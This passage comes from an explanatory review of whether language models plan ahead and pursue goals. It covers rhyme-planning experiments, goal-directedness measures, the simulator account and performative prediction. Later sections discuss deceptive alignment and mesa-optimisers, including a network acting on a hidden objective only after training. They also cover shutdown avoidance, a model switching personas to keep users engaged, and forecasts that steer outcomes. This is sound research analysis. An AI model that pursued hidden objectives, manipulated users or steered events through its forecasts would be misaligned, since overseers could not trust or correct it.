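Hanna and Ameisen also tested Qwen3 on 985 opening lines for couplets. The largest of the five models produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, but its method differed from Claude's. It showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. As that line neared its end, features that detect this directed the model's attention back to the last word of the first line. The model then copied the sound of that word forward and produced a word that matched it.

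To test for forward planning, the researchers suppressed the features for the sound at the end of the first line and added those for a different sound. The largest model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a fair result given that it rhymes correctly only 60% of the time. The words before the rhyme also changed.

If the model plans backward, the changed words should make the new rhyme easier to reach. The researchers removed the last word from both the new and the original lines, then asked the model to finish them while still pushing it towards the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme about equally often for both, so the changed words had not made it noticeably easier to reach.

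The models did show some planning over shorter distances. In a few couplets, a feature for a word such as "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". Amplifying such features while the model wrote ordinary stories sometimes made it write a whole phrase that suited the word, such as "had a recurring dream". Even in the 14-billion-parameter model, however, only about 10% of the altered stories contained the word, remained coherent and had wording adapted to it.

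### Two studies that seem to disagree

Two other studies of rhyming appear to reach opposite conclusions. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and reports that planning is universal, starting from 1 billion parameters. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested 14 models from the same families and found that only Gemma-3-27B uses rhyme information stored at the line break.

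Maar and colleagues worked with ten groups of rhyming words. To switch a model's rhyme from "-ing" to "-ight", they averaged its activity over many first lines ending in each sound, then added the difference between the two averages at a single token. When they did this at the last word of the first line, most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed correctly. Given a first line that ended in "wing", Gemma-2-9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After the intervention, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

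Researchers tested whether the earlier words prepared for the rhyme by giving each model only the second line, without its last word, and asking it to fill the gap. Without the first line, the prompt no longer showed that the word should rhyme. Every model still produced a word with the right sound more often than chance, including for lines written after the change. For example, "Bathed in a golden" makes "light" likely even without the first line.

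Ma and Rui first used probes at the line break to predict the rhyming word, which came eight tokens later on average. The probes were often right, especially in the largest models of each family. To test whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui ran pairs of prompts with different rhymes, such as first lines ending in "fright" and "fear". They copied the activity at one position from one prompt into the other and counted how often the second line switched to the other rhyme.

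In Gemma-3-27B, copying the activity at the line break in a single layer redirected the rhyme in up to 63% of samples. The rate comes from only five pairs of prompts, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 78%. Around layer 30 of the model's 62, the position that affected the rhyme shifted from the last word to the line break. Ma and Rui traced most of the transfer to five attention heads. In the other models, copying the activity at the line break had almost no effect, even where a probe could detect the rhyme there. The table gives the results for some of the models when Ma and Rui copied every layer at once.

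| Model | Rhyme redirected from the last word | Rhyme redirected from the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3, 70 billion parameters | 75% | 2% |

The studies largely agree in their measurements and differ mainly in what they count as planning. Maar and colleagues could also redirect the rhyme from the last word in every model they tested. They found a strong effect at the line break only in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2-9B, which Ma and Rui did not test.

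Changing the activity at the word "fright" is much like changing the word itself. A model that retrieved the rhyme only at the end of the second line would respond to that change in the same way as a model that planned, so an effect from this intervention can't distinguish planning from a late lookup. An effect from changing the activity at the line break is better evidence of preparation, because the model must have moved the rhyme information there and then used it. But Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme, so even their positive result for Gemma-3-27B establishes forward planning and not backward planning.

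Maar and colleagues' better evidence is therefore the missing-word test, which depends on what the model wrote before the rhyme and not on where it stored the sound. The two studies' tests set different standards, which may explain why this conclusion seems to conflict with Hanna and Ameisen's largely negative result for Qwen3. Maar and colleagues hid the first line and asked whether the second line made the rhyme more likely than chance. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme, and asked whether the altered wording made that rhyme even more likely. With so much else favouring the new rhyme, a small contribution from the wording would be hard to detect.

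A model could also pass the missing-word test by preparing only the last few words. In Gemma-2-9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry information about the rhyme forward, but these usually affected the output only towards the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen saw a similar pattern in Qwen3, where the rhyme mainly affected the output late in the line and a few couplets ended in a prepared phrase such as "in the night".

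The studies also differ in how specific the plan has to be. A model that represents only the required ending, "-ight", can write most of the line before selecting one of the many words that fit. Claude had features for particular words. When Maar and colleagues tried to make models choose "light" over "night" or the reverse, they could change the probability by at most 20% in Gemma-2-9B and 50% in Gemma-3-27B. They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge only in larger models.

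Their question-answering experiments come closer to testing whether a model plans a specific word. They shifted a model's activity at the end of a question from one answer towards another, such as from "elephant" to "whale". In all 23 models, this also shifted the article before the answer in the right direction, which in this example is from "an" towards "a".

In a smaller test, Maar and colleagues gave Gemma-3-27B a prompt in which four of seven keys were lost. When they steered its activations towards the answer "1", the model wrote "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When they instead added "is" to the prompt and left the activations unchanged, it never wrote "1". The wrong verb alone therefore can't explain the wrong number, which suggests that the steering acted on a representation of the answer itself.

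### Which of these models learned only from prediction

Much of this evidence comes from models that had been post-trained. Claude 3.5 Haiku was a finished commercial product, and Hanna and Ameisen ran their main experiments on instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3. Ma and Rui give each model's family and size but don't say whether it was a base model.

In an appendix, Hanna and Ameisen compare the instruction-tuned models with Qwen3 base models of the same sizes. The base models were slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an", with higher recall for "an" at every size from 1.7 billion parameters up. They were much worse at choosing between "is" and "are", and none achieved high recall for "is", although they could work out the number. Hanna and Ameisen attribute the difference to the training data, since the article task resembles ordinary text and instruction tuning includes a lot of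 mathematics. They compared only the models' answers, so the results don't establish that the base models used the same internal features.

Maar and colleagues provide the best causal evidence about base models, which were 11 of the 23 models they studied. Changing these models' activity at the end of a question altered both the answer and the article before it, and the second lines they wrote made the intended rhyme more likely than chance. Instruction-tuned models generally scored higher, so post-training may strengthen planning, but some planning was present without it.

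### How far ahead the plans reach

In the article and verb tasks, the planned word comes immediately after the word that prepares for it. Phrases such as "in the night" extend this distance to two or three words. The longest plans supported by causal evidence are for rhymes. They reach from a line break to the end of the next line, about eight tokens in Ma and Rui's couplets. Claude is the only model for which there is detailed evidence that a plan for a particular word shaped a whole line.

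Rhyme may also be an unusually favourable case, because the form of a couplet fixes roughly where the planned word must go and what it must sound like. When Ma and Rui trained probes on ordinary text, the probes predicted the word eight tokens ahead no better than guesses based on word frequency. Those probes could detect only exact words, so they would have missed a looser plan, such as a decision about what the next paragraph should argue.

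All of these models are small or old compared with the leading models of late 2026. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with model size, and Maar and colleagues found the same. Larger models may well plan further ahead.

Even a much longer plan of this kind would be a weaker form of goal-directed behaviour than pursuing an outcome in the world. A model that plans to end a line with "rabbit" controls the result completely, because it writes every word up to the rhyme. Getting a refund from an airline depends on replies that the model can't choose. Unlike when planning a rhyme, it would need some idea of how the airline responds to different messages, and it would have to change its approach if the first message failed.

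The plan in Claude was also brief. The features for the planned word were active only at the line break, and the study gives no evidence that the plan carried over to another poem. The model still found a rhyme when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", which looks a little like persistence. When they added "green", however, it wrote towards "green" and the line didn't rhyme. Adding "green" isn't a fair test of persistence, because it may have replaced the model's aim and not just blocked one way of achieving it. A fairer test would leave the aim unchanged, put obstacles in the way, and check whether the model still achieved it.

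## What goal-directed means, and whose goal a predictor pursues

Researchers use three accounts of goal-directedness. On the first, a goal is an outcome that a system keeps bringing about as circumstances change, so putting obstacles in the system's way is a fair test. On the second, a system has a goal to the extent that assuming the goal helps an observer predict what it will do. On the third, a system has a goal if something inside it represents an outcome and steers its actions towards that outcome. These accounts mostly lead to the same conclusions about people, but they can lead to different conclusions about language models, partly because a model may be writing the words of someone else who has a goal.

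### Three accounts of goal-directedness

Defining goal-directedness as reliable success makes it easiest to test, since an experimenter can vary the circumstances and count the successes. Failure is hard to interpret, though, because a poor chess player may lose despite badly wanting to win. Success can also mislead, since a marble released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom. The test therefore has to include obstacles that a marble couldn't get round.

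MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, made usefulness for prediction into a number. They started from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that describing a system as having goals is justified when it helps to predict the system's behaviour. Their method expresses a possible goal as a utility function, which gives each outcome a score. It then works out what an agent with that goal would do at each level of competence, if its behaviour were otherwise as random as possible. For a single choice, such an agent takes action a with probability

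p(a) = exp(β U(a)) / Σ exp(β U(a′))

where U(a) is the expected utility of the action and the sum runs over all available actions. With β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more reliably. The goal-directedness of the real system is how much better this imaginary agent predicts its choices than random guessing does:

goal-directedness = max over β of [average log p(a) − log(1/n)]

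where n is the number of available actions and the logarithms are natural.

In their example, a block of cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. The best-fitting β is log 2, which predicts the right move with probability 0.8. The average log probability is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, and the mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always reached the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum with two actions. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would get the same score, because the position of the cheese predicts its behaviour equally well.

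A system scores zero for goal-directedness towards any outcome it can't affect. During training with teacher forcing, the text is fixed in advance and a language model can't change it, so the model scores zero for every goal about what the text will say. The model can affect its own loss, and we can predict its outputs well by assuming that it minimises loss, but this adds little to the observation that it is a good predictor.

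The measure also helps with the problem that every next-token model is optimal for some reward. A program that prints heads or tails at random scores zero for every goal, but one that always prints heads gets the maximum score for the goal of printing heads. The result therefore still depends on choosing a sensible goal to test.

To apply the internal-representation account, researchers need an intervention that changes the outcome the system represents and makes the system act to bring about the new one. The experiments on latent planning in Claude came close to doing this with the last word of a line.

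The table applies the accounts to a thermostat, a chess program that searches possible moves, and a language model continuing the diary of a clerk plotting to ruin his employer.

| System | Reliable success | Goal helps predict behaviour | Internal goal drives action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat set to 20°C | Yes, in ordinary weather, but a lamp beside the sensor defeats it | Yes, but the rule "heat below 20°C" predicts equally well | Yes, in a minimal sense, since turning the dial changes the temperature it maintains |
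| Chess program | Yes, against many opponents, but only on the board | Yes, and no simple rule does as well | Yes, since reversing its scoring rule makes it play to lose |
| Model continuing the diary | Only within the story | Yes for the clerk, but much less for the model across different prompts | Possibly, but the goal may be the clerk's |

The thermostat fits the idea of a goal-directed system surprisingly well, which is a reason to treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. It chooses only between on and off, so each decision can add at most 0.69 to MacDermott and colleagues' measure, while a choice among 30 chess moves can add up to 3.4.

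The diary is harder to classify. If a user adds an entry in which the employer finds the forged accounts, a good model will have the clerk try something else, which looks like persistence. But the same model will have a clerk protect his employer if it is given the diary of a loyal clerk, and it will write the schemer's arrest if it is given a cautionary tale.

### Three possible owners of a goal

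Any goal in the diary could belong to the predictor, the character or the prompt. The predictor is the network itself, which might favour some outcome whatever it is writing. The character is the clerk, whose aim the model may infer without anyone stating it. The prompt can also supply a goal, for example if a user asks for a diary that ends with the clerk in prison.

A base model continues an instruction as it would any other text. The instruction makes some continuations more likely, so a goal in the prompt usually affects the output through a character whose words the model writes. For example, *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how developers can turn a base model into a simple chatbot by beginning the text with a description of a helpful assistant and some sample conversation. The model then continues the text by writing the assistant's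 part.

An experimenter can test whose goal it is by changing one thing at a time. If the goal changes whenever the user names a new target, it comes from the prompt. If it changes with the character while the user's request stays the same, it belongs to the character. If the same outcome keeps appearing across unrelated characters and requests, it is more likely to be the predictor's goal.

### How a model could infer a writer's aims

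In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that predicting text can lead a model to infer the writer's aims. A writer's beliefs and desires lead to intentions, such as persuading a reader, and those intentions produce the text. The beliefs and desires are therefore hidden state, like the position in the Zero-One-Random cycle. To continue an essay on the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient, a model has to infer what else someone with that belief would think.

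Andreas claims that the models of the time sometimes formed partial representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations influenced the text the models produced, much as a person's intentions influence what they write.

To illustrate this, Andreas trained a small recurrent network on an artificial encyclopaedia of 10,000 articles, each with ten statements. A third of the authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and a third believed both, even where the two contradicted each other. No article identified its author. Of the articles the network generated, 31% were consistent with the first kind of author, 33% with the second, and 36% only with the third. A linear probe identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy from the network's activity at the fifth token. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average state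 for the first kind of author, it wrote like that kind of author 89% of the time.

The network as a whole has no coherent beliefs, since its articles contradict one another. Andreas therefore doesn't regard it as an agent, although it can imitate each author in its training data.

The encyclopaedia's authors have beliefs but no aims, so the experiment supports the argument about goals only by analogy. The neuron that tracked sentiment in Amazon reviews is a closer case, because fixing it at its highest or lowest value controlled whether the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews. But praising a product is a very simple aim, and neither experiment tests a goal that takes several steps to achieve.

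### The simulator account

*Simulators*, an influential 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, develops a more general version of this idea. It compares a language model to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a rock and a person, and the person's goals aren't goals of the laws. Similarly, a model applies one learned rule for continuing text, a rule that can produce characters with goals as well as weather reports and lists of dates. The essay calls the model a simulator and the things it produces simulacra.

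According to janus, a predictor can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of skill up to the limit of its own abilities. Improving the predictor need not make its characters better at achieving their goals, because accurately predicting an unskilled agent includes predicting its mistakes. The characters' goals also aren't the network's own, since it would simulate an agent with the opposite goal just as readily, or make a character fail if the plot required it.

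Alternatively, one could describe the model as an agent whose only goal is to predict text or play roles. The essay objects that we would expect such an agent to try to make its text easier to predict, improve its own abilities and avoid being shut down. Because of teacher forcing, training gives the model no incentive to do any of this.

Shanahan and colleagues likewise conclude that the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own. They use the game of twenty questions to show that it need not commit to one answer. A chatbot that agrees to think of an object doesn't have to choose one, and can instead give answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different object. Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could easily commit itself by writing the object down in a hidden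 note. A character's aims can be unsettled in the same way, with several motives remaining possible until the text rules some out.

The argument from training shows that prediction doesn't directly reward a model for steering events, but it doesn't exclude every way a network might acquire a goal. A very capable predictor might learn to choose what to compute by estimating which calculations would be most useful, and that mechanism might later serve some other goal. This is speculative, but proponents of the simulator account can't rule it out from the loss function alone. Researchers would have to look for such a mechanism in trained models.

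### When a simulated character has tools

Developers can connect a model to email, a web browser or a bank account. If the model then sends a threatening email while playing an angry customer, a real company receives it. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases the difference between an agent that acts for itself and one that only plays the part "starts to look a little moot".

Tools also let the simulated agent show persistence. In a story, the model can write that the airline agrees to a refund, but by email it has to deal with the airline's real reply. If it keeps finding new ways to get the refund, the whole system is goal-directed in the sense of reliable success, whether the goal belongs to the network or to the customer it is simulating.

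Whether a goal belongs to the simulated character or the predictor still matters for predicting later behaviour. A character's goal can disappear along with the character when the conversation changes or someone starts a new one. A goal of the predictor could influence many otherwise unrelated conversations, and changing the character wouldn't remove it.

### Mistaking its own actions for evidence

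A simulated agent can also be a poor one, even if the predictor is perfect. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes two reasons. One, which Ortega and colleagues had identified in 2021, arises when the people in the training data knew something that the data leaves out.

Suppose an expert trader has private information and always buys before a price rises and sells before it falls. The records show only the trades and the profits. A model trained on them learns that purchases and sales are equally common and that both are followed by profits. When the model generates a purchase, it still predicts a profit, because in the records a purchase was evidence that the trader knew the price would rise. But the model doesn't have the trader's information, so it buys at random, and its purchases lose money half the time.

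Douglas and colleagues call this an auto-suggestive delusion. They suggest that the same thing happens when a language model doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Once the name is in the context, the model treats it like a statement by an informed writer and goes on to write as if Maxwell were the author.

The test used a simulated padlock with 15 switches. The first ten positions of the code were always the same, and the last five changed at random from game to game. The training games came from experts who knew the whole code, so a small transformer learned that flipping one of the last five switches put it in the right position. When the transformer played, it treated its own guesses as correct too.

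The researchers measured the divergence between the model's predictions that the lock was open and the true probabilities. After they retrained the model on its own games, with failures marked as failures, the divergence fell from 1.39 to 0.18, but the success rate only rose from 16% to 17%. Retraining mostly corrected the model's false confidence. It could not teach the model the code, because the code changed every time.

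### Choosing as if its later moves will be poor

The other problem, which Douglas and colleagues call predictor-policy incoherence, concerns what the agent will do later. Suppose a model learns from records of people playing a game. Half of them open with a safe move, which succeeds 90% of the time whatever they do next. The rest open with a risky move, which succeeds only if their next move is right, and 70% of them get it right. To use the model as an agent, a developer labels a new record as a success and lets the model fill in the moves. By Bayes' rule,

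P(safe | success) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.56

The model therefore gives the safe move a higher probability. But if it opened with the risky move, the label would imply that the next move was right, so the model would choose the right move every time. The risky opening is therefore the better choice for this model, because it would always succeed. The model's probabilities are correct for the people in the records but wrong for its own play.

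Retraining can correct this. The developer lets the model play many games, keeps the successful ones and trains the model on them. Safe openings make up 56% of the games and succeed 90% of the time, while risky openings make up 44% and always succeed. The share of safe openings in the new training data is therefore

(0.5625 × 0.9) / (0.5625 × 0.9 + 0.4375 × 1) = 0.54

Each round multiplies the odds of a safe opening by 0.9, so the change is gradual.

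| Player | Probability of safe opening | Overall success |
|---|---|---|
| People in the records | 0.50 | 80% |
| Model, before retraining | 0.56 | 94.4% |
| After 1 round | 0.54 | 94.6% |
| After 3 rounds | 0.48 | 95.2% |
| After 10 rounds | 0.31 | 96.9% |
| After 30 rounds | 0.05 | 99.5% |

Most of the improvement comes from labelling the record as a success, before any retraining. Retraining then removes the remaining bias towards caution. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating the process leads to an optimal policy in any game with a fixed length and finitely many situations and moves, provided the original model gives every move a nonzero probability.

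They also tested retraining on noughts and crosses. They trained a small transformer on all 255,168 possible games, then had it predict the moves of a winner against an opponent who moved at random. A win scored 1 and a draw 0.5. When the transformer moved first, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.82 after one round of retraining and 0.83 after two. When it moved second, its score rose from 0.62 to 0.68, even though it moved first in every retraining game. Their measure of incoherence didn't fall steadily, but the theory predicts that it will disappear only in the limit.

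More data of the same kind, or a larger model, would not fix either problem, because the model already predicts the data correctly. A better prompt may reduce the excessive caution. If the text indicated that the player was an expert who gets the next move right 95% of the time, the probability of the safe opening would fall to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.95), or 0.49. This works only if the training data contains such experts and the prompt can identify them.

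These results are therefore evidence against the strongest version of the claim that prediction alone produces capable agents. A predictor can imitate the pursuit of a goal, but it may misjudge its own knowledge and abilities because it learned about other people's knowledge and abilities instead. Retraining on successful games removes the misjudgement, but the developer is then selecting training data by outcome, which goes beyond predicting a fixed collection of text.

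### GPT-OSS-20B in grid worlds

Researchers can test both whether a language-model agent succeeds at a task and what the model represents. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. In the prompt, they gave the model a complete map of a square grid with walls and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. They used 300 grids, ranging from 7×7 to 15×15 squares and from open rooms to mazes, with ten attempts at each, and compared the model's moves with the shortest routes.

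The model chose an optimal move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Its moves were always optimal in open rooms, but only 67% were optimal in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a preferred direction.

In another test, the model had to collect a key to get through a locked door, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still collected the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When a key lay on one of two equally short routes, the model collected it 67% of the time. It reached the goal in 71% of those attempts, compared with 76% on the same grid without a key.

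Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training data that keys usually lead to progress in games. If so, the prompt gave the model one goal, while associations from training pushed it towards another. The test with the key can therefore help researchers work out where a goal comes from, as well as measure success.

The researchers then trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's activity before it started writing its reasoning. A two-layer probe identified about 70% of squares correctly, while a linear probe did much worse. The decoded maps were blurred, but on average they placed the model's position and the goal less than two squares from their true locations.

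A mistaken move might still be sensible if the model's internal map is wrong, so the researchers calculated the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the model's actual moves.

| Grids | Moves optimal on the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 97% | 90% | 48% |
| 11×11 | 84% | 77% | 74% |
| 15×15 | 79% | 79% | 60% |
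| Medium wall density (0.4) | 89% | 90% | 82% |
| Mazes | 67% | 66% | 37% |

On average, 58% of the model's mistakes were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of its failures come from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but some of the matches could be chance, since the model has only four possible moves and two of them are often equally good. Overall, the real grid also explained the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map did.

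Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 42% of the time before the model's written reasoning and 66% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. But random guessing is a low standard for a sequence of five moves, because routes often continue in a straight line. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60% during the reasoning, which suggests that the model's activity came to reflect the next move more and the whole map less.

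The evidence for an internal goal that drives action is weaker. The researchers tested for one by copying in activations from versions of the task in which the model's position or the goal was elsewhere. Changing a single layer at the tokens where the probes had worked didn't alter the model's moves. Changing every layer at once did, but only at the tokens for the grid or just before the move, and changing the grid tokens this way is much like editing the prompt. The study therefore shows that the model succeeds fairly reliably in this small world and has representations that could guide its moves, but leaves open whether they do.

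### Tests on base models

Results from GPT-OSS-20B can't show how much of this comes from next-token prediction, because OpenAI also post-trained the model to reason and carry out tasks. Comparing it with the base model would help, but only if the base model could follow the task format well enough for its failures to be informative.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) report one comparison of this kind in *The Persona Selection Model*. They wrote a user message saying that a coin toss would decide which of two tasks the model got, stopped it just before the result, and had the model continue it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer one of the tasks, such as working out the odds of a dice roll, and strongly disfavours the other, such as planning to poison a city's water. In one version, Claude continued with the result that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of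 the time. Across 50 versions, it consistently favoured the result that led to the task it preferred, while its base model gave each result a probability of about 50%.

The model was writing the user's words, not the assistant's, so the preference had spread beyond the character that developers trained. The base model lacked this preference, which suggests that it came from post-training. The test is weaker evidence about whether base models have goals in general, because the researchers chose the tasks based on the post-trained model's preferences. A base model with some other preference would still have scored about 50%.

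Marks and colleagues don't think the result shows whose preference it is. The network itself may have acquired it, or the assistant's traits may have carried over into other text. They also describe how a model could pursue a goal that none of its characters has. If post-training rewarded the model for keeping users engaged, it might learn to switch to whichever character held the user's attention.

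Most other tests of base models measure ability. *APTBench* (2025) assesses a base model's potential as an agent before post-training. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) uses records of coding agents to identify the action that solved each task, as confirmed by an automatic check. It measures how much probability a base model gives to that action, whether the model can distinguish it from actions that would fail, and how often the model's own continuations solve the task. A model could do well by predicting what a competent programmer would do next, without consistently pursuing a goal over a long task.

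*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) tests base models on whole tasks and follows their progress through five stages of pre-training. It also shows that base models are no longer necessarily trained only on ordinary writing. The second stage includes questions, answers and instructions, and from the third stage onwards the training data includes records resembling those of agents carrying out tasks. A model can learn from such records by next-token prediction, but if they came from agents trained with rewards, it would be imitating behaviour that the rewards had produced.

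A cleaner test would use a checkpoint from before the third stage. Researchers could give it a task through the prompt, block its first route to the goal, and see whether it found another. They could then repeat the test with a different character and the opposite goal. If the model persisted towards whichever goal was in the prompt, that would be evidence that prediction can produce goal-directed characters. If it kept returning to the same outcome regardless of the prompt, that would be evidence of a goal in the predictor.

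## Which training conditions reward a predictor for shaping outcomes

When a model trains on fixed text, its predictions can't change the next token in the document, so training doesn't reward it for influencing the text. Suppose two words are equally likely at some point in a story. After the first word, the sentence ends in a stock phrase, and a good model's loss on that ending is 1 bit. After the second, its loss on the ending is 5 bits. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 1 bit on the word and 3 bits on the ending, or 4 bits in total.

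A model biased towards the easy ending might give the first word a probability of 0.9. Half the documents still contain the second word, so the model's loss on the word rises to 1.74 bits. Its loss on the ending stays at 3 bits, because the documents determine the ending. Training therefore pushes the probability back to 0.5.

The bias would reduce the model's loss if the model wrote the sentence itself and a program scored its predictions of its own words. The model would choose the easy word nine times in ten, and its total loss would average 0.47 + 1.40 = 1.87 bits.

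Training on fixed text can still reward the pre-caching that Wu and colleagues observed, because later positions use the network's internal activity from earlier positions. The network's predictions don't affect later positions, because the training program discards them after calculating the loss.

### Objectives that training did not reward

A network might still acquire an objective that isn't part of the loss, if a network with that objective also predicts well. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what a system was optimised to do from what it optimises for. They call a system an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents. A bottle cap was designed to keep water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because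 it doesn't search for anything.

Training searches through possible weights, and it might find a network that runs a search of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser and the criterion it searches by a mesa-objective. Programmers choose the training objective but not the mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and its training score is the same either way. The two objectives lead to different behaviour only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects.

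A predictor could be similarly ambiguous. Two networks might give the same probabilities on every training document, and so have the same loss, even if one only computes accurate probabilities and the other predicts accurately only as a means to some further end. Hubinger and colleagues call the second case deceptive alignment.

This shows that a model can have an objective that training didn't reward, but gives little indication of how likely that is. Hubinger and colleagues' main example from nature is evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced people who may decide not to have children. They warn that the analogy doesn't hold up under close examination, and say that the conditions under which training produces mesa-optimisers are very poorly understood. Their examples of networks that contain a search come from reinforcement learning, and in some of these examples the designers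 built the search in.

The experiments on language models give little sign of a lasting objective. The study of Claude's rhymes found no evidence that a plan lasted beyond its line, and the base model in Marks and colleagues' coin-toss test showed no preference between the tasks. But neither experiment was a thorough search for such an objective.

Training is gradual, which is a reason to doubt that it would produce a planner from fixed text. A half-formed planner would sometimes sacrifice accuracy for influence, which would raise the loss without any later benefit, so training would tend to weaken the planner before it became competent. A planner could survive by acting on its objective only after training, but so could a network that predicts perfectly in training and prints gibberish afterwards. The reason to expect planners in particular is that planning helps with many hard problems,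 so training might reward planning machinery that later serves another objective.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

Unlike predictions of fixed text, many forecasts affect the events they describe. According to *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), Armstrong and O'Rorke raised this concern in 2017 about "oracle" AI, which only answers questions, and Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" in 2020.

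Suppose a popular app forecasts each morning the probability that a town's petrol stations will run out by evening. If the forecast is below 0.8, drivers ignore it and the stations run out on 50% of days. If it is 0.8 or higher, drivers rush to fill their tanks and the stations run out on 99% of days. The app could publish either 0.5 or 0.99 and be accurate, because each forecast leads to the frequency it predicts.

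The average loss is 1 bit per day when the probability of a shortage is 0.5 and about 0.08 bits when it is 0.99. Over 100 days, the app that causes the panic has a total loss of about 8 bits, while the other has a total of 100. Anyone ranking the apps by loss would therefore choose the one that made shortages almost certain, even though both gave the correct probabilities.

Training on a fixed record gives the opposite ranking. If the record comes from a year when nobody published a forecast and the stations ran out on half of all days, a forecast of 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit. A forecast of 0.99 has a loss of 3.33 bits, because the record doesn't include the panic that the forecast would have caused. Training therefore produces a forecast of 0.5. It would produce 0.99 if the record came from a year of panics, but only because 0.99 would match the frequency in that record.

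In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), characters have this disagreement about a machine that learns to predict anything. An intern worries that the machine will have to choose between several self-fulfilling prophecies. A mathematician replies that it only adjusts its outputs to be more like past observations, whereas a reinforcement learner would look for whatever increased its reward. An economist compares it to a prediction market, where traders might profit by making their own bets come true. Demski doesn't fully endorse any of these views, and which one applies depends on how the machine learns.

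### What the gradient leaves out

The disagreement between the intern and the mathematician comes down to one term in an equation. Let p be the published forecast and f(p) the probability of the event once people have seen it. With natural logarithms, the average loss is

L(p) = −f(p) log p − [1 − f(p)] log [1 − p]

and its slope is

L′(p) = [p − f(p)] / [p(1 − p)] − f′(p) log [p / (1 − p)]

The first term is zero when the forecast is accurate, and otherwise rewards moving the forecast towards the true probability. The second term contains f′(p), the effect of the forecast on the event, so it rewards making the event easier to predict.

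Ordinary gradient training calculates the loss on the outcome that occurred and treats that outcome as given. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) explains that, on average, this produces only the first term. A system that compares the realised scores of different forecasts responds to both terms. The paper gives policy gradients (a family of reinforcement learning methods) and searches over training settings as examples of procedures that would do this.

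Their own example is a newspaper that forecasts a run on a bank, where

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Suppose that publishing a forecast of a bank run changes the chance of a run, and that forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each be accurate once published. With the loss function used to train language models, the forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 each have an expected loss of 0.47 bits, while 0.6 has an expected loss of almost 1 bit. Training on this loss therefore rewards a forecast that makes a run likely as much as one that makes it unlikely.

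None of these accurate forecasts has the lowest loss, however. At 0.9 the first term of the slope is zero but the second is about −1.4, so the loss is still falling as the forecast rises. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.36 bits at a forecast of about 0.97. A run then occurs 94% of the time, so the forecast is overconfident, and it makes a run more likely than any of the accurate forecasts would.

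Oesterheld and colleagues study forecasts that can affect the outcomes they predict. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never exactly accurate unless it assigns some outcome a probability of zero. They also simulated 948 random ways a forecast might affect five possible outcomes, using a score based on squared errors. The distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10.

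A different scoring rule can only partly fix this. With two outcomes, some rules bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to accurate, but they penalise errors at some probabilities far more than equal errors at others. They also still favour either the highest or the lowest of several accurate forecasts. With three or more outcomes, as when a language model chooses between thousands of tokens, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

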